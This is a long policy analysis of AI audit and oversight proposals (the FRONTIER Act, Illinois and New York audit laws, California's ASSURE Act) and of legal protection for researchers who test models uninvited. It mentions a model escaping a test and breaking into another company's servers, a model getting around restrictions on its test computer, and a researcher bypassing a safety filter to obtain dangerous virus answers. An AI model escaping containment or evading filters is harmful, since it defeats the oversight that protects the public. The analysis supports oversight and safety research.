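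The audit section does not protect developers from lawsuits, whereas the original version of California's SB 813 shielded the developers of certified models. The audit section instead gives immunity to the IVO, and only for claims about catastrophic risks. Lena, the pharmacy customer injured by a drug overdose, could still sue Alder.

Another provision bars any government from regulating an activity using information that companies gave CAISI about it. This might help developers, perhaps unintentionally. The draft also directs CAISI to refer problems found in audits to the Attorney General, and a developer could argue that the Attorney General may not use the developer's own submissions against it. The FRONTIER Act does not contain this restriction.

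### The FRONTIER Act

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of the Great American AI Act framework. *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) lists three Republican sponsors (Obernolte, Erin Houchin of Indiana and Scott Franklin of Florida) and three Democratic sponsors (Trahan, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia).

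#### Who needs an auditor

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) splits the draft's single audit into two. A "large" developer would need an annual compliance audit, and a "very large" one would also need regular assessments by a licensed IVO. Both terms apply only to companies that have trained or started training a frontier model, and both depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

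These definitions would cover a different group of companies than Illinois does. All the companies in this table have trained a frontier model.

| Hypothetical company | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: $4 billion in revenue a year, $15 billion spent on AI in three years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up: $60 million in revenue and $2 billion spent on AI, both over three years | No | Yes | No |
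| Retailer: $2 billion in revenue a year, $800 million spent on AI in three years | Yes | No | No |
| Private laboratory: no revenue, $5 billion spent on AI in three years | No | No | No |

The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups that state laws miss, but the last company would not be covered, however dangerous its models are. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the scheme, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

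#### The annual compliance audit

Much of the compliance audit clause matches the one in Illinois, including the rules on the auditor's competence, financial ties and pay, and on the report's contents and publication. The auditor does not need a license.

The bill defines the auditor's access more clearly than Illinois law does, because it expressly includes personnel and systems. However, a federal auditor would check only whether the developer followed its framework, while an Illinois auditor must also consider the developer's transparency reports, redactions and public statements.

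The bill is inconsistent about whether the Under Secretary receives an unredacted audit report. One clause provides for a copy with the developer's redactions, but another requires any developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. If the second clause prevails, federal officials would learn more than Illinois officials do.

#### The IVO assessment

The IVO would assess whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve acceptable mitigation, using the same cost-benefit test as the draft. The assessment would cover models the company uses internally as well as those it releases. The IVO would have the same access as under the draft, and "systems" presumably includes the models, so the IVO could ask to test Alder's model with the safety filter off. The bill does not require it to test anything, however.

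The IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes first. If Alder's IVO reports on March 1 that the danger threshold is too high, Alder has until March 15 to explain what it will do. The IVO then has a week to give an opinion on whether that is enough. By March 31, Alder must send this opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the March 1 report.

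The assessment provisions do not clearly require Alder to follow the IVO's recommendations. Alder could reply that it intends to keep its threshold. The public might never see the IVO's opinion of that reply, because the duty to publish covers only the original report. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. An IVO's finding could therefore have greater legal consequences than any state audit report would.

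The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on work. Illinois's audit requirement and New York's proposed one have no such condition. Waiting for an available IVO protects developers from a shortage of assessors, but the duty would never begin if the Under Secretary licensed nobody. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

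#### Penalties and protection

A developer that skipped an audit or refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. A year's delay could cost up to $365 million, which is far more likely to matter to a company like Alder than Illinois's $1 million maximum for a first violation.

The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, but sets no fine. The main sanction is losing its license. Unlike the draft, the bill lets an IVO keep its license after a model fails the test if the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This change is important because the draft could have punished honest assessors for their clients' decisions.

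A licensed IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a federal law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency treatments. If an IVO carelessly overlooked a weakness and the model then caused $5 billion in damage through a cyberattack, the victims could not recover anything from the IVO.

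There is a reasonable case for some immunity, because an IVO with a few dozen staff could never pay for such a disaster and might not find insurance, so the best assessors might stay away without protection. But the bill protects careless IVOs as well as careful ones, which removes one of the main reasons auditors have to be thorough. The unlicensed firms that perform the annual compliance audits would get no immunity. The bill also omits the draft's whistleblower section, which would have protected independent contractors as well as employees.

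### Verification without records

SB 1047 would have required developers to keep detailed test records, but neither federal proposal contains an equivalent rule. Without such records, an auditor who arrives in December cannot confirm that a developer tested its model in March.

The FRONTIER Act requires very large developers and their IVOs to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for five years. This requirement preserves the evidence an IVO relied on but does not require developers to create any. The penalty clause appears to cite the wrong subsection, so a developer that destroyed these materials might not face a fine.

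The first compliance audits would have particularly little to examine, because a developer would have to publish its framework and hire an auditor by the same deadline, one year after enactment. An auditor who started immediately might have no history of compliance to check. The Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, and could solve much of this problem by including record-keeping among them.

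### What would happen to the state audit laws

The sponsors want a single national standard. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says the June draft would raise leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to the national level. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* says the sponsors introduced the later bill to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations".

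The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft exempted rules on what happens at or after a model's release, so a state might have saved parts of its law by arguing that they concern released models.

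The FRONTIER Act would expressly bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning third-party auditing, with no end date. It would clearly block New York's S10373, which would require an annual outside check. The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such rules, which suggests that it also covers existing laws. Illinois could therefore make only a weak argument that its audit duty is not new because Governor Pritzker signed it before Congress acted. Unless Congress overrides it, the Illinois law would let developers comply through a federal scheme with equivalent audits.

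The bill would probably leave California's two auditor laws in force, because they impose duties on auditors and the bill protects only developers. Alder's federal compliance auditor might still need to register in California if the audit also covered compliance with a California law.

The ban on state rules would apply from enactment, but the federal duties would start later. This table shows what would happen to Alder if the bill became law on July 1, 2027.

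| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | States lose the power to require audits |
| December 28, 2027 | Federal rules for licensing IVOs are due |
| January 1, 2028 | The Illinois audit duty would have begun |
| July 1, 2028 | Alder must have a compliance auditor |
| August 1, 2028 | The first available IVO gets its license (an assumed date) |
| August 1, 2029 | Alder must have an IVO |
| February 1, 2030 | The first IVO report is due at the latest |

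If the federal scheme replaced the Illinois audit, Alder would get a deeper review after a delay. The retailer in the earlier table would get no audit at all, because the ban on state rules covers every developer, including those that no federal auditor would examine.

States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports and sue for federal penalties, which would help if a future administration neglected enforcement. But no state could add a record-keeping rule that the federal law lacks or test a stricter audit, and one federal official would decide who gets a license in every state. If states could still set their own rules, a company might face several overlapping audits, but a weak rule in one state would do less damage than a weak federal rule.

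### OpenAI's endorsement

In early September, OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). On September 15, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers at a Washington roundtable that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News reported that OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. Lehane said the company had told the sponsors it could support the IVO mechanism, according to Sina Finance's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026).

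The endorsement is consistent with "reverse federalism," OpenAI's stated reason for supporting the Illinois audit. The company would presumably also prefer one set of auditors to several. But the bill differs from what OpenAI requested. OpenAI wanted rules based on a model's capabilities, while the bill covers companies based on their computing power and money. The IVO would also report on its own schedule, so Alder could release a new model between reports without waiting for approval.

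Other developers have accepted outside scrutiny, for instance by signing the White House accord, but may not support this bill. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic favors would have more continuous access than an auditor. A company can sincerely support audits and still oppose emergency orders or a particular licensing test.

### Critics of both proposals

Some critics thought the June draft was too weak. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The House Democrats' commission on AI also found it inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was more favorable to the July bill but called for changes.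 By then the bill had gained emergency orders and lost its three-year expiry date.

Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, also wanted changes. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he sought a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

Some on the right also oppose overriding state law. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's article on the June draft, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If the sponsors dropped the provision, they would lose one of their main arguments for the bill, a single standard, and perhaps some of the industry's support.

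### After the November 2026 elections

Congress had not passed either proposal by early December. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on July 23 and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan. The June draft was only a basis for discussion, but the later bill keeps its audit scheme. On the day OpenAI gave its endorsement, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

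Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Democratic leaders will be able to schedule hearings and votes on an audit bill, which may be stronger than the June draft because their party's AI commission criticized that draft. The bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

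The FRONTIER Act will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, which would delay all the federal audit dates. The Illinois audit duty would still be due to begin on January 1, 2028.

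## California's ASSURE Act: auditors inside AI companies

On December 7, 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would have the state assign evaluators to work inside the largest AI developers. The bill would also let state officials issue emergency orders, reportedly including orders to stop training a model. AB 1 is only a proposal, and its terms could change quickly, as they did with SB 53, when legislators removed an audit clause about six weeks after adding it.

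The advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI co-sponsor the bill. Encode also co-sponsored SB 53, and Secure AI Project helped shape the Illinois audit law. Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405, which creates California's registry of AI auditors, and chaired the committee that added SB 53's short-lived audit clause (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

### The incidents SB 53 may have missed

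*The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's official summary, argues that SB 53 leaves the public dependent on what companies choose to reveal. It is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, even the attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the state. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that involve actual harm, so a model escaping a test and breaking into another company's servers might not count.

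AB 1 would extend the definition to cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026 and shorten the reporting deadlines. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. AB 1 would give them 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk.

The summary does not specify when the 24 hours would start. Alder might see strange network traffic on Monday and need until Thursday to work out that its model had caused it. An on-site evaluator could at least tell the state whether Alder had needed those three days.

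### More companies, and earlier stages

SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AB 1 would apply its strongest requirements, including the embedded evaluators, to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The table applies both tests to the hypothetical companies used earlier for the FRONTIER Act, all of which have trained a frontier model. It divides their three-year totals evenly across the years.

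| Hypothetical company | Heavier duties under SB 53 | Strongest duties under AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder: $4 billion in revenue and $5 billion in AI spending a year | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up: $20 million in revenue and about $670 million in AI spending a year | No | Yes |
| Private laboratory: no revenue, about $1.7 billion in AI spending a year | No | Yes |
| Retailer: $2 billion in revenue and about $270 million in AI spending a year | Yes | If more than $100 million is for frontier research and development |

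AB 1 would close a real gap, because the private laboratory would escape both the Illinois and federal audits, and a company can be dangerous long before it sells anything.

The $100 million threshold is also close to the price of a single frontier training run. On processors that each perform 10^15 operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 28 million processor-hours, which would cost $83 million at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. With salaries and failed experiments added, almost any company that trains a frontier model would spend more than $100 million that year. The bill's distinction between frontier developers and large ones might therefore exclude hardly anyone at first, though it would exclude more companies as computing got cheaper.

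Washenko reports that the bill would extend the state's rules to model development. The official summary mentions one risk assessment before a company uses a frontier model internally and another before it releases the model. The first assessment matters because Alder's staff might work for months with a model that no customer has seen, perhaps with its safety filter off. SB 53 already requires large developers to send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state, but AB 1 would make them finish an assessment before that use began.

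Both assessments could still come after most of the training was over. During training, oversight under the bill would probably depend on the evaluators and the emergency orders. Governor Newsom's November 18 recommendations, described in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), went further. They called for independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, and proposed a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The summary of AB 1 does not mention such a cap.

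### Evaluators whom the state assigns

In every audit law and bill covered so far, the developer chooses its own auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rely on the companies' own evaluations or on "company-selected vendors". Under AB 1, the state would assign the evaluators, so Alder could not choose a lenient one or drop one who had written a harsh report.

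The summary does not identify the evaluators' employer. They could be civil servants or work for private organizations that the state picks, perhaps from those it designates under SB 813 or lists in the new registry. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) calls them independent auditors, which fits either arrangement.

The summary also leaves out who would pay the evaluators. If Alder paid its evaluators directly, they might still worry about annoying the company, even though it had not chosen them. California could instead pay evaluators from a fee on every large developer, much as New York will fund its new AI office. Developers would pay about the same, and no evaluator would depend on one company's goodwill.

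Staffing could be harder than funding. If California assigned four evaluators to each of ten companies, it would need 40 people with rare skills, more than the 36 in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit shortly before enforcement began. The state would have to compete for them with the companies they would evaluate.

The evaluators' value would depend mostly on their access, which the summary does not describe. An evaluator who worked in Alder's offices without access to its computer systems would learn little. Amodei has promised evaluators embedded at Anthropic ongoing access like that of employees, which could include internal messages and the meetings where staff decide whether to release a model. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, published two weeks before Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, argues that a reviewer who sees only what the company selects is "external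 but not independent". To meet that standard, AB 1 would need to let evaluators attend meetings and open records without asking Alder each time.

The summary also omits how long an evaluator would stay at one company, who would receive the findings, and whether the public would see any of them.

### From a warning to a halted training run

AB 1 would empower the California Office of Emergency Services to issue emergency orders, but the summary does not explain how an evaluator's finding would lead to one. Suppose that ten weeks into a training run, an evaluator at Alder sees the model getting around the restrictions on its test computer. The office would have to learn of this and decide whether it justified an order. If evaluators had to go through Alder's management first, the warning could arrive too late.

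AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that in an emergency, state officials could stop a company from training a model. Bauer-Kahan's less specific summary says the office could use emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to disclose information about one.

If a model escapes while it is still in training, stopping the run is an obvious way to contain it. But if an evaluator finds that a half-trained model has become alarmingly good at designing viruses, there may be no incident to contain, because nothing has escaped and nobody has been hurt. Whether the state could halt training then would depend on how the bill defines an incident. This may be the bill's most important definition, because a warning is most useful before anything has gone wrong.

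AB 1's power to order disclosure, which SB 53 does not give any official, could matter more in ordinary use. The office could presumably demand the logs of Alder's escaped model while staff still remembered what had happened. It is unclear from the summary whether such an order would require Alder to inform the state, the public or the owners of the affected computers.

The summary of AB 1 includes no time limit for an order, no right to appeal it and no penalty for ignoring it. The FRONTIER Act is much clearer about this process. It sets a deadline for referring a danger and limits how long each suspension can last.

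Bureau of AI raised a similar concern about Newsom's recommendations, which included an emergency shutdown power that LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) called a "kill switch". Without clear criteria, officials would have to decide under pressure what counts as an emergency. The article advises companies to write down observable warning signs in advance, such as a model acting outside its test environment or showing unexpected autonomy in research work. California could do the same for its officials. It should probably also keep a general shutdown power, because a list written in 2027 will miss some of the dangers that exist in 2030.

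Mistaken orders could be expensive. A run on 10,000 processors at $3 an hour each costs $720,000 a day. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last up to 45 days, which would cost Alder more than $32 million if it could not use the processors for anything else. An evaluator might hesitate to raise an alarm that could cost that much. Written triggers would help here too, since the evaluator could cite a listed trigger instead of having to justify a suspicion.

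Officials would also need to know that their order could work. Stopping training is fairly simple, because developers save copies of the model along the way and can resume later. Withdrawing a model that a pharmacy chain or a hospital already relies on is harder. Bureau of AI calls an order that nobody can carry out "a paper control". SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but the summary of AB 1 does not mention such a duty.

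### What each kind of auditor would notice

An embedded evaluator with good enough access could watch events as they happen, while an annual auditor has to reconstruct them later from documents and interviews.

| Event at Alder | Annual compliance auditor | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Alder releases a model before testing it for biological risk | Finds the late test months afterward by comparing dates | Could object before the release |
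| A model in training becomes much better at hacking, and staff write nothing down | Probably never learns of it | Could see the test scores that week |
| Managers press the safety team to narrow a test | Learns of it if someone mentions it in an interview | Could be in the meeting |
| Alder's website exaggerates its outside testing | Should find it when comparing public statements with records | Might not think to look |
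| Alder's safety meetings get a little shorter every month | Could notice the change from one year to the next | Might get used to it |

How much an annual auditor misses depends partly on luck. If an undocumented lapse lasts ten working days and the auditor visits for 20 days at a random point in a 250-day working year, they have about a 12% chance of overlapping. In practice the chance would be lower, because Alder would know when the auditor was coming.

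Good records reduce this disadvantage. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act "begins too late" without truly independent verification and records made at the time. An embedded evaluator could supply some of those records. If Alder later claimed that its head of safety had approved a release at a meeting, the evaluator's dated notes might show that the meeting never took place.

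An annual audit suits other purposes better. Its scope is fixed, so the auditor has to check every promise in Alder's framework, including the routine ones, while an embedded evaluator would tend to focus on whatever looked most dangerous. In Illinois, the audit also produces a report that the public can read. But an annual audit would be nearly useless for deciding whether to halt a training run, because the run could end before the auditor arrived. Emergency powers therefore strengthen the case for embedded evaluators.

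A company could have both embedded evaluators and an Illinois auditor. Unless Congress intervenes, the largest developers will need an Illinois audit from 2028, whatever California does. An Illinois auditor could ask Alder for anything the embedded evaluators had sent the company in writing.

### Getting too close, and knowing too much

Lilian Edwards called embedded evaluation a recipe for cultural capture, referring to evaluators whom Anthropic had invited. Having the state assign evaluators would remove part of the problem, because an evaluator's next posting would depend on the state and not on Alder. But the evaluator would still need help from Alder's engineers to understand the code, and might become friends with them or hope to join Alder later at a much higher salary.

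Rotating evaluators would help, but each new one would need training. If an evaluator needs three months to learn how Alder works and leaves after six, the state loses half of each posting to training. Overlapping the postings, so that newcomers work beside experienced evaluators, would reduce that loss. The state could also forbid evaluators to work for a developer for a year after their posting there ends. Legislators cut a similar 12-month ban from AB 1405, so they might resist including one here.

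Evaluators who stay long enough may also start doing the company's job. Alder's engineers could ask one how to fix a weak safeguard, and a helpful evaluator would probably answer. That evaluator would then be judging a safeguard they had partly designed. Staff might also take fewer precautions if they assumed the state's evaluator would catch their mistakes.

The risk of leaks grows with an evaluator's access and time inside the company. An annual auditor can read sensitive files in a supervised room and leave, but an embedded evaluator might learn Alder's training methods by overhearing colleagues. If the state then moved that person to a competitor, Alder would worry even if the evaluator disclosed nothing. Evaluators would also give attackers another target, as the theft of METR's access key showed. California could make evaluators work only on the company's own computers and log what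 they open. But Alder could see from those logs what its evaluators were investigating, so someone outside the company would have to control the logs.

An evaluator who decided that the state was ignoring a danger would face a harder choice. The summary includes stronger whistleblower protections but does not specify whether they would cover embedded evaluators. SB 53 protects only a developer's own employees.

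### The bill's chances

The political climate is more favorable than it was for SB 53. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, now wants mandatory independent oversight, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America. Amodei has proposed making embedded evaluation a principle of legislation, though a company that prefers to choose its own evaluators may object to ones the state assigns.

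Congress could still block the bill. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding duties on third-party auditing, which would probably rule out AB 1's evaluators. Bureau of AI reports that a November update would instead set a federal floor for state laws and guarantee embedded access for independent verification organizations. Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy outlined another federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. It includes emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and Jacobs said it would set a floor and let states adopt stronger protections.

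## Legal protection for researchers who test models uninvited

A researcher who tests a public AI model without the developer's permission may lose her account and could in theory face a lawsuit or prosecution. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not protect her. Her legal position depends mostly on the developer's terms of use, a federal computer-crime statute from 1986, and a US copyright rule against breaking digital locks.

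### An uninvited test of Alder's filter

Suppose Ines, a university biologist, pays for an ordinary account with Alder, the hypothetical developer. Alder claims that its safety filter blocks dangerous questions about viruses, and its terms of use forbid customers from bypassing the filter. Ines finds a way around it, sends 1,000 test questions and gets answers to 80. She wants to publish the 8% failure rate.

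Alder's strongest claim is that Ines broke the terms she had accepted. Alder could close her account the same day without going to court. Suing for damages would be less attractive, because Alder would have to show what the breach had cost it. A thousand questions use very little computing power, and embarrassment over an accurate result is a poor basis for contract damages.

Losing the account could still hurt Ines badly if her other research depends on it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

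The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. Companies can sue under it, though they usually have to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they merely use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Ines typed her questions into the box Alder provides for them, so a claim under the Act looks weak. Alder could argue that its filter puts the blocked answers off limits. But the model composes each answer on request, so Ines did not open any stored file that Alder had closed to her.

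She would face more legal risk if she had used a colleague's login, read other customers' conversations, or returned under a new name after Alder banned her. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled against a company that kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop.

Researchers who test a model uninvited are unlikely to be prosecuted. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has been that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, which it defines as testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. A filter's failure to block dangerous biological information might count as a security flaw, but a model's tendency to give women worse medical advice than men probably would not. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so the model's developer could still sue and a state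 could still bring charges under its own law.

### The copyright claim

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, bans circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Alder could argue that its filter is such a measure because it controls access to copyrighted software. But Ines never obtains the software, only some answers that the filter should have stopped.

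Every three years, the U.S. Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from the ban on bypassing digital locks in Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). In the round that ended in 2024, researchers requested one for AI "trustworthiness" research, which includes testing for problems such as bias as well as security flaws. NTIA (2024), the Commerce Department agency that advises the Office on exemptions, supported an exemption. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024), a group that included the industry's Hacking Policy Council, argued that the many signatures on an open letter showed that legal uncertainty was discouraging research. Opponents quoted in IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI* replied that the request was too broad, that the evidence was thin, and that nobody had identified a digital lock on a generative AI model.

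The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) refused the exemption in its final rule. The Office explained that petitioners must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that section 1201 itself is hurting lawful uses or is likely to do so within three years. Suzy Wilson, an official at the Office, said that an exemption would not have relieved the harms the petitioners described, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Those harms came from companies' control over access to their own services. Repealing section 1201 would not stop Alder from closing Ines's account.

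Wilson added that the refusal was not a judgment on the underlying policy. The Office called section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies" (Ritti, 2024, *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions*).

Although researchers lost, they gained a statement from the Office that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. A court could disagree, but Alder would have to explain why the Office was wrong. Companies still try to use the section against unwelcome users of online services. Techdirt reports that Google sued a firm that collected its search results, and that a judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile it.

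An exemption for good-faith security research already exists. Since 2021 it has applied even if the researcher broke some other law, but it does not cover distributing circumvention tools, as GitHub's *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021) points out. Ines might qualify if she cracked the encryption on a copy of Alder's model that runs on her own phone, but the exemption would not cover her releasing a program that let everyone do the same.

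That exemption will probably continue. It appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, and on October 28, 2026 the Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices. Renewed exemptions will last from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* also sets deadlines for arguments on ten classes of new, expanded or contested exemptions. Supporters had until December 7, 2026 to file evidence, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. To get an exemption for AI research, petitioners would need to overcome the Office's 2024 reasoning with an example in which a lock, rather than a company's decision to close an account, prevents lawful research. The encrypted model on Ines's phone might be such an example.

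| What Alder could do | Strength against Ines | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Close her account | Strong | Little more is needed |
| Sue for breach of its terms | Clear breach, small damages | Measurable losses |
| Sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Weak | A borrowed login, other customers' data, or a return after a ban |
| Sue under section 1201 | Weak | Breaking encryption, or distributing a tool that breaks it |

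Even a weak legal claim can deter researchers. Ines might win against Alder and still spend more on lawyers than on her whole study, so she has a reason to avoid the test even if she understands the law perfectly.

### The 2024 proposal for a safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its vulnerability disclosure policy, the published rules for testing its systems and reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also promise not to suspend researchers' accounts. The second promise would help Ines more, since suspending her account is the easiest action for Alder to take against her.

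The paper widens the Justice Department's definition of good-faith research from security research to research on any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy normally forbids. The wider definition would cover studies of medical advice as well as the virus test. To keep ordinary rule-breakers from claiming the same protection, a company could let trusted universities or nonprofits approve researchers' accounts. It could instead give suspended researchers an explanation and a way to appeal. The paper also argues that companies should not be the only judges of good faith.

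The paper's evidence that researchers hold back comes from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, who describe people choosing milder tests, sharing results only with friends, or waiting to see what happens to whoever goes first. These accounts are plausible, but they do not show how many studies were never done. The paper also cites dozens of published attacks on AI models, so fear has not stopped the field. It probably deters researchers without a well-known employer more than it deters famous laboratories. Developers' own access programs may not help those researchers much, because the authors report a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get access.

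*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the case for legal protection to the federal government in June 2024. It pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security researchers but had done nothing similar for AI safety research. In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer had comprehensive protections for outside evaluation and that developers' policies often discouraged it.

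### Whom to tell about a flaw

Even with a promise not to sue, Ines would still have to work out where to send her results. Longpre and many of the same colleagues addressed this problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which borrows heavily from software security. They propose a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and rules of engagement for the people who look for them. Each developer would run a disclosure program that accepts many kinds of flaw and includes a legal safe harbor. Shared infrastructure would send each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

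The last proposal matters because Ines's method might also work on a model made by Birch, Alder's rival. A pharmacy chain that builds its chatbot on Alder's model would want to know about it too, but Ines may not know that the chain is Alder's customer. If she wrote to each company separately, some would hear weeks after others, and one might threaten her even if another thanked her.

A single report led the US government to restrict exports of Anthropic's models in June 2026. According to public accounts summarized by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a US company told senior officials that researchers had found a way past a model's safeguards and could use it to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, even to its own foreign employees in the United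 States. The department lifted restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A standard report might have helped officials judge how serious the flaw was and whether other companies' models shared it. The episode also gives developers a new reason to fear what researchers disclose and to whom.

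### What developers promise in 2026

HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who look for flaws in their systems, has made the most direct attempt to supply the missing promise of legal protection. On January 20, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor statement for good-faith AI research. It accompanies an older statement on security research, and CyberScoop describes it as extending similar protection to people who study AI safety and unintended behavior.

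A company that adopts such a statement declares that good-faith research is authorized and that it will not take legal action over it. If Alder adopted it, Ines would have authorization, and Alder could hardly accuse her of unauthorized access. Alder would benefit too. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* suggests that authorizing research in advance may help a company distinguish a test from a data breach under some privacy laws, so it could avoid having to report the test as a breach.

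But HackerOne's statement is only a template, and it protects Ines only if Alder adopts it. Even then, another customer whose data Ines saw could sue her. A promise not to sue also doesn't stop Alder from closing her account, so Alder would have to promise separately to keep it open.

IBM's safe harbor policy (IBM, 2025) protects good-faith research into a "security flaw or vulnerability". Researchers must try to avoid harm to individuals, the public and IBM, and must use the results primarily to promote security or safety. The wording leaves unclear whether the policy covers research into biased medical advice, and whether bad publicity from published findings counts as harm to IBM.

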